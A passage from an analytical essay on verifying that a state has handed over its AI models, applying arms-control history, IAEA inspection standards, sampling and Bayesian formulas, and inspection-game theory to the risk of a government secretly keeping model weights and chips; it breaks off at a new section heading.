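Such a project would depend on an accurate estimate of hidden chips, but the top of MIRI's range is fifty times the bottom. At the low end, a secret project might be a small laboratory with one old model, while at the high end the authorities might need a very large project of their own to learn what the cheater could do. A receiver that plans to pause therefore has more reason to count the holder's chips accurately than to hunt for every copy of the weights.

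## Would detection come in time for a response?

A receiver that discovers a retained model can still lose if the holder profits from the copy before anyone stops it. Nitze's definition of effective verification allowed for this by requiring discovery in time for a response. The condition compares two lengths of time:

breakout time > time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to respond

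Breakout time is how long the holder needs to turn what it kept into a decisive advantage. Within that time, the receiver has to notice that something is wrong, establish who is responsible, agree on what to do, and do it.

Suppose breakout takes 12 months. Inspectors notice an undeclared building after five months and need two more to show that the holder is running a forbidden model there. Governments then spend three months agreeing on a response and one month carrying it out. They finish after 11 months, one month before breakout. If they take five months to agree instead of three, they finish a month too late, even though the inspectors were just as fast.

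### The deadlines of nuclear inspectors

The IAEA plans its inspections around a simpler version of this test. Under its agreements with states, it aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. To decide what is timely, it estimates how long a state would need to make the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for unirradiated compounds and mixtures, 1 to 3 months for material in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already prepared everything else, including secret workshops, rehearsals with dummy parts and tests of the bomb's other components.

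The agency used these estimates to set goals for how quickly its inspectors should notice a diversion. The goals were one month for material that a state could use directly in a bomb, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and one year for material that still needed enrichment or similar processing. The agency could allow more time in a state where it had concluded that everything was declared.

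Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought these goals left far too little time. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), he found the estimate for metal reasonable because in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could therefore have its bomb parts three weeks before the one-month deadline. He argued that even if inspectors noticed the diversion on the first day, the IAEA's staff would not have time to report to its board, nor the board to the UN Security Council. The agency also inspected less often than its goals required, because it was short of money and member states resisted.

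Iran's case supports his point that the later steps are slow. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the country's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The Obama administration estimated that these limits would raise the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The extra time was meant to allow for sanctions and, if they failed, military action. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran's breakout time shrank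 after it began to exceed the limits in 2019. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put it at about 12 days.

The Iranian target also covered only plants inspectors knew about. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a hidden centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would probably use less than 100 kilowatts and fit in about 500 square metres. By the earlier estimate, one copy of a trillion-weight model needs about a ninth of that power.

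### How often to inspect

The number of useful inspections depends on how long the response takes. Suppose breakout takes nine months and the response takes three, including the time to attribute the violation and decide what to do. Inspectors then have six months to find the violation. If they visit every three months with a 60 per cent chance of finding it each time, they get two chances and an 84 per cent probability of finding it in time (1 − 0.4²). If they visit every month with a 30 per cent chance each time, they get six chances and an 88 per cent probability (1 − 0.7⁶).

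If breakout takes four months, inspectors have only one month to detect it in time for a response. The quarterly visits come too late to help, and the monthly ones give a single 30 per cent chance of detection.

| Breakout time | Time to respond | Time left to detect | Quarterly visits, 60% each | Monthly visits, 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | 84% | 88% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | 60% | 66% |
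| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0% | 30% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 60% | 66% |

The last two rows show that cutting the response time from three months to one, while keeping visits quarterly, raises the chance of timely detection from zero to 60 per cent.

The table assumes that the holder knows the timetable and starts cheating just after a visit. Unannounced visits would help most when breakout is fast. They would give quarterly inspectors about a one-in-three chance of arriving during the decisive month, raising their chance of finding the violation from zero to about 20 per cent.

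The table also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detection. But if the holder hid its chips somewhere inspectors never go, the sixth search is no more likely to find them than the first. In the extreme case, where every visit can find only what the others would, six monthly visits together give a 30 per cent chance of detection and two quarterly visits give 60 per cent. A receiver that relies on many light inspections therefore needs them to differ, for instance by sending some teams to check electricity records and others to interview staff.

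Inspections can also lengthen breakout time. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American technical report, finds that verification both raises the probability of detecting a cheater and lowers the value of evasion. A holder that fears a surprise inspection might split its chips among many sites, run them only part of the time and avoid hiring anyone new. These precautions slow its project.

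Working slowly also has a disadvantage for the holder, because it gives inspectors more time. Suppose the holder uses fewer chips, which cuts the monthly chance of detection from 30 per cent to 5 but lengthens breakout from nine months to 27. If a response takes three months, inspectors have 24 months to find the project in time, and their chance of doing so is 71 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁴). At the faster pace it is 88 per cent, so slowing down helps the holder, but by much less than the fall in the monthly chance suggests.

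### When breakout begins for a retained model

The IAEA starts counting time when a state diverts its material, because it assumes the state will use the material at once. A retained model can sit on a drive for years before breakout begins, and during that time inspectors have nothing to find except the drive.

Breakout begins when the holder starts to use the copy. Following the IAEA's cautious method, the receiver should assume that the holder has already hidden its chips, written its software and chosen its staff. The time left then depends on the holder's goal. If it wants to break into computer networks, it could begin within days, and no inspection timetable would be fast enough. The receiver can protect itself against this by repairing its software and isolating its most important systems before the transfer. If the holder wants to build a stronger model, it might need months or years,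 depending on its hidden chips and how much its AI speeds up research. The timing test is useful mainly against this second plan.

After an alarm, inspectors also have to establish who is responsible. The alarm might be an undeclared building full of chips, an attack on the inspectors' own network, or an engineer's report that a copy exists. If they find a copy of the weights, they can compare it with the file the holder handed over. Even if someone had trained the copy a little further, so that its digital fingerprint no longer matched, comparing the weights directly would usually still identify it. The comparison can show which model it is, but not who kept the copy. The holder could claim that a thief copied the weights before the transfer, and the claim might be true.

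Attribution takes longest when the rule is vague. SALT II banned encoding the signals of a missile test when this impeded verification, but never defined when that was the case. As Krass describes in SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, the Soviet Union had been encoding its signals in earnest since 1977 and used codes increasingly after signing the treaty in 1979. President Reagan formally charged it with a violation in January 1984. American monitors had known about the encoding all along, and the dispute was about whether it broke the rule. A transfer agreement that forbids "unauthorised use" of a model without defining it would invite the same kind of dispute. A rule that no copy may exist outside a list of named data centres would be much easier to apply.

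### Iklé's question

In a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé complained that the arms control debate concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen afterwards. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

An earlier version, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), sorts the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would deter cautious governments better than adventurous ones. He also thought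 they would be hard to sustain, because the injured country would often be unwilling to endanger other policies over an evasion that had already succeeded.

The American defence analyst Brad Roberts returned to the article forty years later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), which explains why Iklé doubted that restoration is enough. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured country only rebuilds the weapons it gave up, the cheater is no worse off than before the agreement, and it is better off if nobody catches it.

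Let *G* be the gain from cheating successfully and *p* the chance of being caught in time. If being caught only cancels the gain, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* on average, which is more than zero unless detection is certain. For cheating to leave the cheater worse off on average, the punishment must also harm the cheater by more than *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. With an 84 per cent chance of timely detection, that is about a fifth of the gain. With a 30 per cent chance, it is 2.3 times the gain. A holder that expects its copy to make it the leading power in the world would see a very large *G*, and perhaps nobody would dare to threaten a punishment 2.3 times as large.

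Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to do more than restore its military position. He thought it should treat the violation as evidence of hostile intentions, spend more on defence than it had before the agreement, and accept a sharper military competition. He admitted that this would mean a "double sacrifice" for the injured country, so a cheater might not believe the threat. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts similarly doubted Washington's will to answer Soviet violations.

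The record since then has mostly supported the doubters. Ifft, a former American arms control negotiator, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. He cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran, and the time the UN took to arrange inspections in Syria after the first allegations of chemical weapons use there. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful, since by 2001 many treaties had their own bodies for handling complaints, and the Security Council had become a last resort for several of them. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. But Roberts adds that when an agreement has many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, a problem Iklé had less reason to consider because he was writing about a contest between two blocs. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North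 Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states were similarly uninterested in Iraq's.

A retained AI model could divide an international body in the same way. A government that depends on trade with the holder and does not expect the copy to be used against it might prefer to accept the holder's explanation.

Roberts also thinks governments find it convenient to question the evidence when they would rather not act. American allies had some reason for scepticism after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. In a control transfer, the first evidence may well be an informant's statement or an intercepted message that the receiving government cannot publish without exposing the source. Other governments would then have to take that government's word or wait for better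 proof, which takes time.

### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

Two of the best-known violations in nuclear arms control each took about six years to reach an outcome after the United States found or first raised them.

American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in the summer of 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, and this one was deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. In January 1984, the Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. The Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. It agreed to tear the radar down in September 1989, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament in October that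 the radar had violated the treaty.

This slow response still came in time, because breakout would have taken longer than the six years. The radar had never gone into operation, and a country would need many radars and interceptors to defend itself against a missile attack. It is harder to tell how much the American response achieved. Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, but Gorbachev had also decided to improve relations for his own reasons.

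The other violation concerned the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials believed that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, as early as 2008. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher, so each test could look legal by itself. The United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the limit and later deployed it. In December 2017, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

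Russia kept the missile. The American response was restoration in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to build similar weapons, but it came after Russia had deployed its own. The balance of nuclear forces changed little, since both sides still had thousands of other warheads.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is also one of four cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, along with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. One question the paper considers for each case is whether the violator cared more about the outcome than the governments trying to enforce the agreement. This question is relevant to AI because a holder that has risked everything to keep a model will probably care more than most members of an international body.

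If enforcing a control transfer took as long as it did in these two cases, the response would come too late to be useful against a fast-moving AI project. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that often became incoherent within a page, in February 2019, and released GPT-5 in August 2025. The time between them was only a few months longer than the dispute over the 9M729.

### What governments might do about a hidden model

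Proposals for responding to cheating on AI agreements differ in how quickly governments could act and in what they would need to know first. Under the agreement MIRI proposes, the response would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to destroying the cheater's AI infrastructure. MIRI's author distinguishes deterrence by denial, which prevents a forbidden project from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the cheater suffer for trying. An attack on a data centre would do both. The author imagines governments willing to attack even if the target treated this as grounds for military retaliation.

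This threat is believable only if the governments making it share MIRI's fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. A leader who expects to lose only some trade secrets and a few months' lead to a hidden model has no reason to risk war over it, and the model's holder knows this. The threat is also weaker against nuclear-armed states, which are the most likely holders.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage would deter such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Since each rival could act alone and in secret, without winning a vote in an international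 body, the decision might take only days or weeks.

Rivals can only sabotage what they can find, however. Satellites can see the building that houses a training run on a hundred thousand chips, but a retained model on a few dozen chips could be in any office basement. A state that had given up its own frontier models might also have lost some of its ability to attack networks. And if rivals could sabotage on suspicion alone, an honest holder could lose its data centres because of a false report, which gives holders a reason to refuse the transfer.

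Daley suggests milder and more gradual consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to the other side's markets, and a procedure for quickly challenging suspicious activity. Governments could impose these consequences on weaker evidence because they could reverse them if the suspicion proved wrong. He also wants monitors to follow large training runs in progress, because a late discovery gives no warning. This monitoring helps against a holder that is training a successor, but not against the retained copy itself.

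### Why seizing one copy does not restore the earlier state

Seizing a drive with model weights on it doesn't deprive the holder of the weights if it has another copy, whereas seizing stolen plutonium reduces the thief's supply. Finding the drive would also be evidence that other copies exist, because it proves that the holder was willing to cheat, and someone who risked keeping one copy would probably make a second in case the first failed.

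The holder may also have used the model already, and losing the weights would not erase what it gained. It could have a list of flaws in other countries' software, stolen passwords, or designs for better training methods. It could also have trained a smaller model on the retained model's answers, a common way to pass on much of a large model's ability.

The other states cannot easily return to their earlier position either. Iklé's idea of restoration depended on the injured country being able to rebuild what it had given up. If an international body kept the surrendered models in storage, as Wiesner's idea of supervised depots suggests, it could return them within days. But the engineers who ran them might have left, and the chips might be in use for other work. Returning all the models would also end the transfer, so one cheater could undo an agreement that every other member had kept.

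Governments can still seize the holder's computing hardware, which it cannot copy. If inspectors seize 4,000 of its 5,000 hidden chips, it can do only a fifth as much work, however many copies of the weights remain. A seizure could also reveal who supplied the chips and who worked on the project. So although finding a copy of the weights is the clearest proof of a violation, the response should aim mainly at the chips.

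### Arrangements that lower the confidence needed

If a receiver cannot be very confident of finding a retained model, it can arrange the transfer so that finding one late does less harm, though every way of doing this has a drawback.

The holder could carry out the transfer in stages, as the Baruch Plan and Wiesner's colleagues proposed for weapons. If it puts its chips under supervision before it gives up its models, breakout becomes slower before anyone depends on the agreement. MIRI's proposal would let owners keep running today's models on supervised chips, so they would not have to lose most of their business at this step. The holder could then hand over its older models, and the receiver could inspect for a year before accepting newer ones. If inspectors found a retained copy during that year, it would be of an outdated model, and the other states would still have their own models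 to respond with.

Staging also gives the two sides time to test their methods together. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the test ban treaty. He thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in short cycles that the parties could revise, because the technology will keep advancing in the meantime.

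The main drawback of staging the transfer is delay. If the parties want the transfer because they fear a race, part of that race continues for every year that staging lasts. A perfect record in the early stages is also weak evidence of compliance in the last, because a government that plans to keep only its best model has every reason to hand over the older ones honestly.

Another arrangement is to let the receiver keep systems stronger than any the holder could have retained, so that the holder would have to catch up before its copy could be decisive. This would improve the chance of timely detection more than any improvement in inspection alone. If the receiver's lead is worth 12 months of the holder's work, a breakout time of four months becomes 16, and with a three-month response the inspectors have 13 months instead of one. Under the assumptions of the table, the chance of timely detection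 rises from zero to 97 per cent with quarterly visits (1 − 0.4⁴), and from 30 to 99 per cent with monthly ones (1 − 0.7¹³).

But building those stronger systems carries all the dangers that made the parties want a transfer, and everyone else has to trust the receiver with the systems. If the receiver is a rival state, the holder would be accepting the inferiority it feared in the race. An international body might be easier to accept, although its members would argue about who could give it orders. The receiver could reduce the everyday risk by locking the stronger models away and using them only after a proven violation. Thieves would still want them, though, and models that nobody had practised using might be of little help in an emergency.

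The parties can also shorten the time needed to decide on a response by agreeing on the consequences of a violation in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, a country that suspects a violation usually raises the matter with the other side, waits for an explanation, and may later adjust its own forces or leave the treaty. Each step can start a new argument at home and among allies.

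The 2015 Iran deal was designed so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained to the Council of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. But the three governments did not start the procedure until six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019.

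An agreement on AI could remove that choice by making the first step automatic. For example, if inspectors found an undeclared group of more than 1,000 chips, the holder might have to switch off all its declared AI chips within 48 hours and keep them off until it explained the discovery. According to MIRI, inspectors can easily check that chips have no power, but owners cannot use the chips while they are off.

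Automatic consequences punish honest holders for false alarms. If each monthly inspection has a 2 per cent chance of raising one, an honest holder has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.98¹²). It would be reluctant to sign an agreement that shut down its AI industry every few years over a false alarm. The receiver might respond by making the trigger less sensitive, but then real violations would also go unnoticed. The parties can limit the damage by automating only steps they can reverse within days, and by compensating a holder that turns out to be innocent. Governments would then have to decide on harsher measures, such as seizing chips or bombing a data centre, and they may not agree before the breakout time runs out.

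## What detection probability is enough?

Before accepting a transfer, a receiver can calculate how likely its inspectors must be to find a retained model. It needs to estimate how thoroughly they can search, how much suspicion should remain if they find nothing, how much suspicion it can accept, and whether the prospect of a search would deter the holder from cheating. The calculation is short, but nobody has measured its inputs for AI. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 ways of checking limits on AI research by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. The AI figures in the examples below are therefore illustrative.

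### How many places to search

Suppose a holder could hide things in *N* places and has put one item in each of *r* of them. Inspectors pick *n* places at random and search them. Each item has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the search, and inspectors come away with nothing only if all *r* items escape. Their chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

If the holder has hidden ten items among 1,000 places, inspectors need to search about 259 places for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They need to search 777 if it has hidden two items, and 950 if it has hidden only one.

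The IAEA rearranges this formula to decide how many containers of nuclear material its inspectors should measure. It sets *r* to the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kilograms, and inspectors would have to measure 438 for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. With the American threshold of 4 kilograms, the state would need only two containers, and inspectors would have to measure 684.

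The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. In 2001 it listed only 20 and 90 per cent. It can accept a probability as low as 20 per cent partly because it also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has touched the material since the last inspection.

The real chance of detection can be lower than planned, because inspectors also have to recognise a problem when they measure it. Suppose one of 1,000 containers is a dummy, inspectors measure 900, and their instrument exposes a dummy eight times in ten. Their chance of finding it is 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). A state can exploit this by taking a little from many containers. Inspectors will almost certainly measure some of those containers, but they may mistake a small shortfall for measurement error. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick checks and more precise measurements.

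Sampling could work well for AI chips that the holder has declared. Suppose it has declared 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers of eight, and the receiver worries that someone will run 100 copies of a retained model, which would take about 1,600 chips, or 200 servers. If inspectors could tell what a server had been running, they would need to examine 186 servers for a 95 per cent chance of catching this. For the same chance of catching a single copy running on two servers, they would need to examine 9,705.

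A stored copy of the weights is much harder to find by sampling, because nobody has a list of the places where it could be. Let *c* be the chance that the copy is in one of the places inspectors know about. Their chance of finding a single copy is then *c* × *n*/*N*, which cannot exceed *c* even if they search every place they know about. If the receiver thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the copy is in one of the holder's known data centres and offices, searching them all would give it at most a 40 per cent chance of detection.

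Hidden chips raise the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that monitors could mostly find undeclared facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips if the owner did not try to hide them. If the owner did try, monitors could not rule out hidden facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The paper calls finding hidden chips the sub-problem that decides whether verification succeeds, because inspectors who can't find them monitor only the chips that owners choose to show.

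Some methods can find a violation without a list of places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programmes to remain useful even if a developer splits its work among many small sites. The sampling formula also covers informants, with people in place of hidden items. If 20 people know about a retained model and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling the receiver, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5 per cent if only one person knows. The calculation is too optimistic if the holder chose the 20 people for their loyalty, or if they all fear the same police.

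Inspectors may also find evidence of the copying, but only while it lasts. The IAEA estimates its chance of detecting such events from how often it inspects and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose the holder's network logs would show that someone had copied the weights, but the holder keeps its logs for 90 days and inspectors read them once a year. If the copying happened on a random day, there is about a 25 per cent chance that the evidence still exists when inspectors arrive. Requiring holders to keep their logs for a year would raise this to 100 per cent, but it would not help if someone had falsified the logs or copied the weights by a route the logs did not record.

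### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the holder kept a copy. In 100 such transfers, 20 holders would keep one. If inspectors catch half of these cheats, the other ten pass along with the 80 honest holders, so the residual risk after a clean search is 11 per cent (10 out of 90). If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, only two pass, and the residual risk is 2.4 per cent (2 out of 82).

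The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is

residual risk = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*]

where *q* is the prior suspicion, the probability before any inspection that the holder kept something, and *d* is the detection probability.

| Prior suspicion | Residual risk if *d* = 50% | Residual risk if *d* = 90% | Residual risk if *d* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
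| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

Two governments can trust the same clean inspection report and still disagree about whether the holder cheated. Suppose the search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a kept copy. A government that thought cheating 2 per cent likely beforehand would now have almost no doubts, while one that thought it 90 per cent likely would still put the chance at about even. The American senators who wanted proof that there were no Soviet violations were nearly as suspicious as the second government, and more inspections would have done little to reassure them.

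Because there are no past transfers to count, the receiver has to judge *q* from the holder's past conduct, how much the holder would gain by cheating, and whatever the receiver's own intelligence services know.

A 20 per cent suspicion of a problem falls to 5.9 per cent if two independent searches, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, find nothing. If the second search just covers the same ground as the first, the suspicion falls only to 11 per cent.

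### False alarms

Inspectors also raise alarms about honest holders. If they examine 200 innocent sites and have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each one, they will suspect ten on average in every round, and the chance of a round without a false alarm is about 1 in 28,000. An alarm somewhere in the country is then almost no evidence of cheating, because honest holders nearly always set one off too.

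The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm very low and gives 1 per cent as an example. In 2001 it usually set this chance at 5 per cent or less. At 1 per cent, the 200 sites would still produce two false alarms a round.

The usual remedy is to check suspicious sites again, and the IAEA calculates a follow-up sample when its inspectors find a discrepancy. If each further check also wrongly suspects 5 per cent of innocent sites, a second check leaves one false alarm every two rounds and a third leaves one every 40. But each check can also miss a real violation. If each has a 90 per cent chance of catching a site that is hiding something, the chance that all three catch it is only 73 per cent.

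How confident a receiver should be that an alarm is real also depends on how much it suspected a violation beforehand. If it initially put the chance of a violation at 20 per cent, it should be about 88 per cent sure that an alarm remaining after the three checks comes from a real one. If it started at 2 per cent, it should be only about 38 per cent sure, so it would be more likely to punish an innocent holder than a guilty one if it acted on the alarm alone.

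### How much residual risk to tolerate

Suppose inspectors have found nothing and the receiver has worked out the residual risk. It should accept the transfer if

residual risk × *k* × *L* < *B*

where *k* is the chance that a retained copy would prove decisive, *L* is the loss if it did, and *B* is what the receiver gains from the transfer compared with having none. Dividing both sides by *k* × *L* gives the highest residual risk the receiver should tolerate, *B*/(*k* × *L*).

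Krass discussed this approach for SIPRI and thought only part of it could work. Analysts had estimated the risk of nuclear power plants by multiplying the probability of an accident by its consequences, and could do the same for some treaties. Engineers could, for example, work out how likely a secret nuclear test was to escape detection. But the calculation also requires measuring a treaty's benefits in the same units as its risks. Most of the benefits of arms control were reduced tension and a lower risk of war, which Krass saw virtually no way to measure.

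The receiver can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring both sides as chances of the same disaster, as in the earlier comparisons with a race, which cancels *L*. If an honest transfer would lower the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, and a retained copy would lead to disaster half the time, the receiver should tolerate a residual risk of up to 10 per cent (0.05 / 0.5).

With *R* as the highest tolerable risk, the inspectors need a detection probability of at least

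*d* = 1 − *R*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *R*)]

| Highest tolerable risk | *d* needed if *q* = 2% | *d* needed if *q* = 20% | *d* needed if *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no inspection needed | 56% | 89% |
| 1% | 51% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A receiver that accepts at most a 1 per cent risk needs a detection probability of about 96 per cent if its prior suspicion is 20 per cent, but only about 51 per cent if it is 2 per cent. Lowering that suspicion, for instance by letting the holder's staff talk freely for a year before the transfer, could therefore help as much as a large investment in inspection.

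A very low tolerable risk also implies that the alternative to a transfer is not much more dangerous. If a receiver accepts at most a 1 per cent risk of a retained copy, and thinks such a copy would lead to disaster half the time, it is implying that the transfer would reduce the danger by only half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the race between states is very dangerous cannot consistently set the limit that low, unless they think some other agreement would remove most of that danger.

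It would also be hard to show that inspectors had reached the higher detection probabilities in the table. The receiver could test the inspectors by having volunteers hide practice copies. To be 95 per cent confident that the detection probability was at least 51 per cent, it would need the inspectors to find five copies in a row. For 96 per cent they would have to find 74 in a row, and for 99.6 per cent, 748. Even if they found every copy, the test would show only that they can find what volunteers hide, and a state would have far more money and skill for hiding copies.

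### When cheating does not pay

The chance of detection also affects whether the holder cheats. Game theorists study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which one party decides how to inspect and the other decides whether to break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the first serious work on these models to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) commissioned studies of arms control inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reports that the models also cover auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

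*Applications of Inspection Games* discusses ticket inspection on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger who never pays breaks even when inspectors check one trip in 20. If they check more often, buying a ticket is cheaper. In theory, the fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short in Munich partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

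He applies the same reasoning to a state that has signed a treaty. This is the earlier calculation of how heavy a punishment must be, solved for the detection probability instead. If *G* is again the gain from successful cheating and *C* the cost of being caught, cheating does not pay when

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *C*)

Krass compared a 90 per cent standard for reassurance with a 30 per cent standard for deterrence. He thought there was "no objective answer" about which to use, because it depended on how hostile the parties were and on the consequences of a violation. Thirty per cent may have been reasonable for a small secret nuclear test, from which the tester would have learned little. If inspectors of an AI transfer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a receiver who initially put the probability of a violation at 20 per cent would still face a 15 per cent risk after a search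 that found nothing.

The detection probability needed for deterrence rises quickly with the holder's expected gain if the punishment stays the same.

| Gain from cheating | Cost of being caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% |

A government might be near the top of the table if it expects a hidden model to give it a few months' lead in software, and would be near the bottom if it expects the model to make it the leading power in the world. The receiver could threaten a heavier punishment, but it can only take away what the holder has. The holder's own estimate of the gain is the one that matters, so a receiver that thinks a copy would be nearly useless should not assume that the holder agrees.

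Deterrence works only if the holder knows the detection probability or overestimates it. Inspectors also have to find a violation in time, since a cheater that wins before anyone responds faces no penalty. *Timely inspection and deterrence* sets a critical time within which inspectors must discover the violation.

### False alarms and the temptation to stop inspecting

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Let *a* be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest holder and *F* what the accusation costs it. Avenhaus's condition for the holder to prefer honesty then becomes

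*d* > (*G* + *a* × *F*) / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose *G* and *C* are both 100 and *F* is 50. A 5 per cent chance of a false alarm then raises the required detection probability from 50 to 51 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance raises it to 60 per cent. False alarms therefore matter much less for deterrence than the size of the gain, as long as they are fairly rare and the holder can clear its name.

False alarms can also remove the receiver's reason to inspect. If the holder is always honest, inspections produce only false alarms, so the receiver would do better to stop them. But if it stops, the holder has no reason to stay honest. Avenhaus shows that when the receiver is free to choose whether to inspect, permanent honesty cannot be a stable outcome. The holder will cheat just often enough to make inspection worthwhile. For example, if the receiver gains 20 times as much from catching a cheat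 as it loses from a false alarm, the detection probability is 90 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, the holder will cheat about once in 361 times.

This result depends on both sides calculating perfectly, but the underlying problem is familiar. A government that has paid for ten years of inspections and found nothing will face questions about why it keeps paying. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector credibly announces its methods in advance and inspects regardless of past results. If it chooses the right balance between missed violations and false alarms, the holder does best by staying honest. A transfer agreement could make this commitment by fixing the number of inspections and paying for them in advance, so that a later government cannot quietly cut them.

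In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write that an inspection scheme should ideally induce legal behaviour. Avenhaus also reports that when sites differ, inspectors should concentrate on those where cheating brings the most benefit, and that cheaters will concentrate there too. In an AI transfer, inspectors would therefore spend most of their time on the newest models and the people who had access to them.

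Krass thought game theory useful for describing some kinds of decisions, but "hopelessly inadequate for the treatment of real verification problems", because analysts have to simplify so much to solve the equations. Officials have also complained to game theorists that they always assume a state might cheat, even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that a state does best by complying without working out what it would get by cheating. He is right, but this doesn't answer Krass's objection, because game theorists still treat a government as a single player with one payoff. In a real government, one ministry might keep a copy of an AI model without telling the president, or a president might accept a treaty that the army wants to break. The games are more useful for finding out which quantities matter than for predicting whether a particular government will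 cheat.

### The same formulas with different inputs

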